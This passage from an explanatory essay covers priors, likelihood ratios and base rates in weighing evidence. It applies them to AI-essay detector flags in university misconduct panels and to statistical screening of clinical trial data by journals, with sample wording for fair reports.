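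The prior of 1 in 505 million is also too low if police had good independent reasons to search that backyard. A tab from the home of someone who had threatened the victim should have a higher prior than a tab picked at random from the whole state. The proposal shows well why a large ratio can mislead, but its final odds are unreliable if the prior is wrong.

Forensic scientists have not agreed on the best way to express the strength of evidence, partly because they do not know how listeners understand each form. A sensible expert would give both the likelihood ratio and a count, since a listener who misreads one may notice the mistake from the other.

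### What universities and journals can borrow

University panels and journals usually work without a judge to screen the evidence or an opposing expert to challenge it. Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means a panel needs to find only that misconduct is more likely than not. American federal rules use the equivalent standard for research misconduct.

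The prior matters just as much under a lower standard of proof. With the same essay detector, a panel would need a prior of about 18% to be 95% sure of misuse after a flag, and a prior of just over 1% to be more than 50% sure. If 2% of essays are machine-written, a flag makes misuse 63% likely, so 37% of students would be wrongly punished if a panel punished everyone who was flagged.

Panels can still use most of the advice for courts. A report on a flagged student could say: "This detector flags about 1 honest essay in 100. We checked 10,000 essays this term, so we would expect about 100 flags even if nobody had cheated."

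Without a judge, the person chairing the panel has to screen the evidence. The questions in Rule 702 work as well for a detector or a test for copied answers as for hospital data: whether there were enough data, the method is reliable, and it was applied properly. Kaye and Stern suggest asking experts which other analyses they tried and what they found. They also recommend sharing the data and methods before a trial, which would give an accused student or researcher time to find help checking them.

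Blinding is easy for a university. A lecturer can compare an essay with the student's earlier work before learning the detector's score, and include a few unflagged essays by other students in the comparison. Otherwise the lecturer's opinion may just reflect the score.

Journals can describe a problem with data without accusing anyone. After a screening exercise like Carlisle's, an editor could write: "We tested about 5,000 trials. We would expect chance to produce at most one result as extreme as yours, and we found 82. Please send us the patient records and explain how you assigned patients to groups." The editor would be describing the evidence fairly while allowing that a mislabelled table or a mistake in randomisation could explain the result.
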